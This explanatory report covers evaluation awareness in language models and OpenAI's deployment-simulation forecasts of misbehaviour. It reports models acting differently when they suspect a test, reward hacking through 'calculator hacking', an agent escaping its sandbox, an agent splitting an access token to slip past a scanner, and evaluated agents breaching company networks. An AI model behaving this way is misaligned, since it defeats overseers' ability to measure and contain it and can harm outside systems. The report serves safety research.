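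How often the model remarked on testing also depended on its incentives. In one version of a scenario, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its release, and in another they told it that a low score would. These remarks became more common during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly.

Such remarks are rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding tool and 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT. None showed that the model knew it was in real use.

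However, a model that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is. In a scenario about falsifying logs, o3 reasoned about graders and oversight in 54.9% of runs at the end of this training stage, but the released model did so in only 2.7%. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped mentioning the grader.

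*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) shows that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning contains no detectable remarks about testing. The researchers studied two models trained to write more type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program uses, in code for tests than in code for real use. After they removed all detectable remarks about testing from the models' reasoning, the difference in type hints was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in the other. Because the researchers had trained this difference into the models, the experiment does not show how often silent recognition of a test affects behaviour.

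Heidari and colleagues found little connection between ordinary open models' internal activity and their remarks about being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty questions showed no sign of test awareness, and a prompt's probe score hardly predicted which responses would (correlations below 0.19). But when the researchers shifted the activity towards the pattern associated with tests, such remarks became more common in three of the four models they tried.

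### Experiments that change only the cues

The most direct way to test the fourth claim is to give a model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports such a test of two Anthropic models, using a task that gave them a chance to cheat. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

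*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models whose answers were biased towards their own values. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation made the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias. Without the note, most models showed few clear signs of recognising a test. The paper argues that unspoken awareness of being tested was unlikely to have caused the original bias, since the note would not have changed the answers of a model that already knew it was in a test.

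Models can also respond to cues about monitoring, which need not involve a test. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports that Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told someone might monitor their answers than when told nobody would. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

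These experiments show that some models change their behaviour when given an explicit cue. The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary tests, where the signs of testing are less obvious. Telling a model that its behaviour is being tested may also act as a hint to behave well.

Other experiments have found small effects. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

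### Which way behaviour changes

People usually worry that models behave better in tests. In work summarised by Bharadwaj, the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mentioned testing more often and looked safer as a result. But Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

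A model's behaviour seems to depend on what it infers the test is measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks that one model, Qwen3-32B, made about tests. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI that measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

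| What the model thought the test measured | Share of test runs in which it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in its material | 22.8% |
| All test runs | 46.1% |

A model that suspects a hidden attack has a reason to ignore unexpected instructions, and a genuine warning can look like an attack. A developer who relied on this test would have underestimated how well the models behave in deployment. The figures don't prove that the mistaken guess caused the failures, because the scenarios that most resembled an attack may also have been the hardest. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

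### What developers report

Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models, and it has sometimes made them distrust their own tests. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often said that they were tests. Anthropic expected that the model had recognised many of the others as tests without saying so.

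Counts of such remarks are hard to compare between models, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The two models could still have recognised tests equally often. If both had recognised 60% of the tests, for example, the older model would have mentioned about 72% of those it recognised and the newer one about 27%.

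Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also uses the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears to have shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

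The card gives little information about whether the model behaved better or worse in those transcripts, or by how much. cheema is right to object, because readers can't correct the audit results without this information. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two models are the same apart from their safeguards, so peralice's experiment gives one indication that awareness improves behaviour. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a similar gap. Mowshowitz concludes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that awareness is much higher than before and that the evidence about its effect is mixed.

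Reflection, the company behind the open model Beam, measures how often Beam states that it is in a test, both during safety tests and during ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using another model to flag these statements in Beam's reasoning and answers. A much higher rate in the safety tests would suggest that the tests look artificial. Reflection found similar rates except in tests where users try to talk Beam out of its safeguards. In those tests, Beam sometimes stated that the user was attempting this, which Reflection thinks may be useful.

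Reflection used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't cover people's actual use of Beam. The report also acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In separate audits of dangerous behaviour, Reflection discarded runs in which a judge thought the model was aware of the test, but this leaves in any runs where Beam recognised the test without showing it.

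### Exam formats or tests?

Most of these findings could be right and the tests still trustworthy if models mostly recognise the look of a test, as Devbunova's first probe did, and seldom act on it. Developers could then solve much of the problem by making tests look more like real requests. They might have to keep doing so, since OpenAI says that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replayed conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

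*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Test designers may therefore do better to make tasks more plausible than to add realistic detail.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving models the same tasks in four versions, with or without an exam layout and with or without other signs of a test. The researchers would assign the versions at random and count bad actions instead of remarks about being tested. If only the layout changed behaviour, the sceptic's remedy of a more natural layout should work. If the other signs changed it too, that remedy would not be enough. If neither did, recognition would be harmless on those tasks. The researchers would also need closely matched cases from real use, because a model might react to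 signs they had not thought to vary.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A drop like Fable 5.2's, from 34% to 7%, would usually show up with about 30 runs of each version. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% would take about 8,000 of each, so finding no difference in a few hundred runs would not rule out an effect of that size.

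## How accurate are forecasts made before release?

A tester can avoid many of the signs of a test by using requests that real people have already made. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model and treats its rate of misbehaviour as a forecast for actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts with what happened after release for models in the GPT-5 series. The paper is OpenAI's assessment of its own method, though it reports the failures in detail.

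### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
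4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way, compare the rates, and check whether the list missed anything important.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The sample left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and chats with attached files, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

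A version of GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work. For all nine, the grader also read the model's written reasoning.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The other forecast was that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

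The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026. It says this was before the launch, but the dates of its measurement window imply that the model launched on 5 March. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at GPT-5.4's results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which nobody could have fitted to the results but which the team made after OpenAI had released the model.

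### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

The simulation can be compared with the difficult prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of misbehaviour at each of three launches. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Six of the forecasts based on the prompts were wrong, and three of those were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is close to chance.

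Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes. These changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large.

### How close the predicted rates came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts of how often a model would misbehave, one for each kind of misbehaviour at each of three launches. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold difference counts the same. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

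The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that separates common problems from rare ones will correlate strongly with rates that vary this much. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The registered comparison used a stricter score, which penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. For rare events, the simulation's penalty minus that of the previous rate is approximately

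q · ln(b / s) + s − b

where q is the observed rate, s is the simulation's forecast and b is the previous model's rate, all per 100,000 replies. A positive result means that the simulation did worse.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
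| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| All 20 kinds | | | | +64.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, while a forecast that repeats the previous rate cannot predict any change. But the simulation lost this advantage by predicting that GPT-5.4 would invent facts half as often as GPT-5.2, when the rate rose. It was more accurate than the previous rate on 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its total penalty was higher. Most of the difference came from calculator hacking.

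Which set of forecasts one scores also matters. The p-values below are the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it had no real advantage:

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| April forecasts, after corrections | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

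The team made the corrections after seeing the results. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look less accurate as a forecast than it was. A coding error had also weakened the difficult prompts. Both mistakes favoured the simulation. The forecasts from around the launch date, the only ones that could have informed the release, had no clear advantage over either alternative.

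### Calculator hacking

The simulation's best catch and worst miss both involve *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. For example, a model asked for 18% of 2,350 might send the calculation to the browser and treat the step as research. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training in a way the developers did not intend.

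The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. A list of known problems would not have included it, so searching ordinary conversations has an advantage here. But the behaviour was fairly common, and it is the only new misalignment the team knows of in this period's ChatGPT traffic, so this one retrospective success is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer behaviours.

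The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved. Instead, the rate roughly tripled.

### Changed conversations and an unrealistic test

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

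- A is GPT-5.4's rate when it replies in GPT-5.2's old conversations, which is the forecast.
- B is its rate when it replies, in the same simulation, in conversations from its own deployment.
- C is its rate in actual use.

The forecast's error is then a product:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B differ only in the conversations used. B and C differ only in how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. Suppose A is 6, B is 10 and C is 40. The changed conversations make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.7, and the unrealistic simulation makes it too low by a further factor of 4. Together they make it too low by a factor of 6.7. If C were 6 instead, the two errors would cancel, and the forecast, A, would equal C by chance.

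Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the unrealistic simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the simulation was unrealistic mainly because it generated replies through different software from the live product, a fault the team says it has since fixed. The kidney-scan model in Toronto failed for a similar reason when its images arrived in a new file format. Software faults are easier to fix than changes in what people ask, but measuring how much the team's fix helped will require new forecasts.

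The conversations also changed while a single model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in users' requests may not be the only cause. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations might have improved their forecasts.

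### What a single reply leaves out

Each replay ends with the new model's first reply, so the user never reacts to it. Suppose a model agrees too readily with someone who has a delusion. The simulation counts that reply, but in deployment the person might answer with a stronger claim, talk for another hour and come back the next day, and each further reply from the model could make things worse. The user's earlier messages were also written in reply to a different model, as in a silent trial of a chatbot.

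Comparing A with B gives some idea of how much feedback from a model's own actions matters for chat. GPT-5.4's own conversations contained its earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, so the difference between A and B includes both this feedback and ordinary distribution shift. Together they changed GPT-5.4's rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

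These results are encouraging, but they concern successive models that come from one company and are used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence that forecasts would be accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. Grading a conversation also cannot measure what happens when a person acts on its advice.

### Whether replayed chats look like tests

Replayed conversations give a model far fewer signs of a test than standard evaluations do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of standard tests. It reasoned about graders or oversight without being prompted in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and 0.8% to 76% of standard tests.

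These replays were unusually favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue another model's conversations, and might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. GPT-5.2 mentioned tests even less often in replays than in real use. Tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, and a commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* thinks this explains the difference when the replay doesn't simulate tools.

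### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times during one task. To replay the task, testers need something to respond to these actions. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast, and rebuilding every system as it was during the original task is often impractical.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They gave it several kinds of help:

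- the original record of the task, so that an identical request could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of real requests and results from other tasks
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulation had none of the extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of the help, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

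The judge was a language model, so a different agent might detect signs that it missed. More usefully, GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of its real rates. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

The record of the original task also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path. If the old agent gave up at an obstacle, the record doesn't show what comes after it, so the simulator has to make up the rest.

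### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time.

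Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that forecasts from public data had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, as for other kinds. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in real use, although the conversations were recorded long before that model existed.

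Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's system of invented and deliberately challenging conversations, and the two tests ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.973. Ordinary chats may therefore provide some evidence about dangerous behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the rankings may match because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as poor refusals and made-up facts.

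### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample of ordinary conversations will contain few rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10 million conversations, the chance that at least one appears in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

| True rate of the failure | Expected number in 1 million conversations | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
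| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If the product then handled 100 million conversations, the 1-in-10-million failure would happen about ten times. If the simulation did catch one such failure in a million conversations, the estimated rate would be ten times too high. These chances hold only if the grader recognises every failure. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

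Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, much as analysts weight logged decisions. Suppose every such failure occurs in the 1% of conversations that involve medication, and 1 in 100,000 of those conversations contains one. A sample of 1 million medication conversations would contain about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 would give the overall rate. The method depends on knowing where failures occur, because the estimate leaves out any that occur elsewhere. If a new ability causes the failure, old conversations may never trigger it.

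### What earlier tests had shown about agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. While employees were using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI says the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging app, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token, so the model split the token into disguised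 pieces and reassembled them later. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit such a barrier, so their records were a limited guide to what the new model would do. A replay could have put the new model in front of the same barrier, but it could have reproduced the escape only if the simulated tools included a weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about and the model was allowed to search for an hour.

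OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of single actions, and replayed a few of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is good evidence about failures like those already seen, but because the tests came from the incidents, they can't show how many other kinds remain.

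More serious breaches happened during testing itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models in a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service.

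There were warnings before the incident. OpenAI's technical report records that agents communicated in unexpected ways in May through Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, and compromised the system in early July, causing an outage. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the later attack as a several-day hack that agents coordinated on a shared message board.

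The warnings came from watching the agents at work, and a test that scored only how many security tasks the agents solved would not have recorded those warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The breach also shows that testing itself can be unsafe. An agent that can reach real systems may hurt people before anyone has decided to release it, whereas a model that labels stored X-rays can't hurt anyone during a stress test.

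OpenAI dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's safety overview for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The OpenAI system card also cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Transformer doubted the good results at the time because GPT-6 Astra was so often aware of being tested.

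The later decision shows that a good result for one version is a poor reason to skip testing the next. It doesn't prove that the tests of GPT-6 Astra were wrong, since those tests were of a different model.

Nobody can check the forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra against public use, because the model was not released to the public. Whenever a forecast prevents a release, nobody can learn from public use whether it was a false alarm, although dangers that forecasts miss are eventually discovered. Williams and colleagues could measure accuracy only for models that OpenAI had judged safe enough to release. A small, closely monitored internal deployment could provide some of the missing evidence about unreleased models, but it would risk more incidents like those in July.
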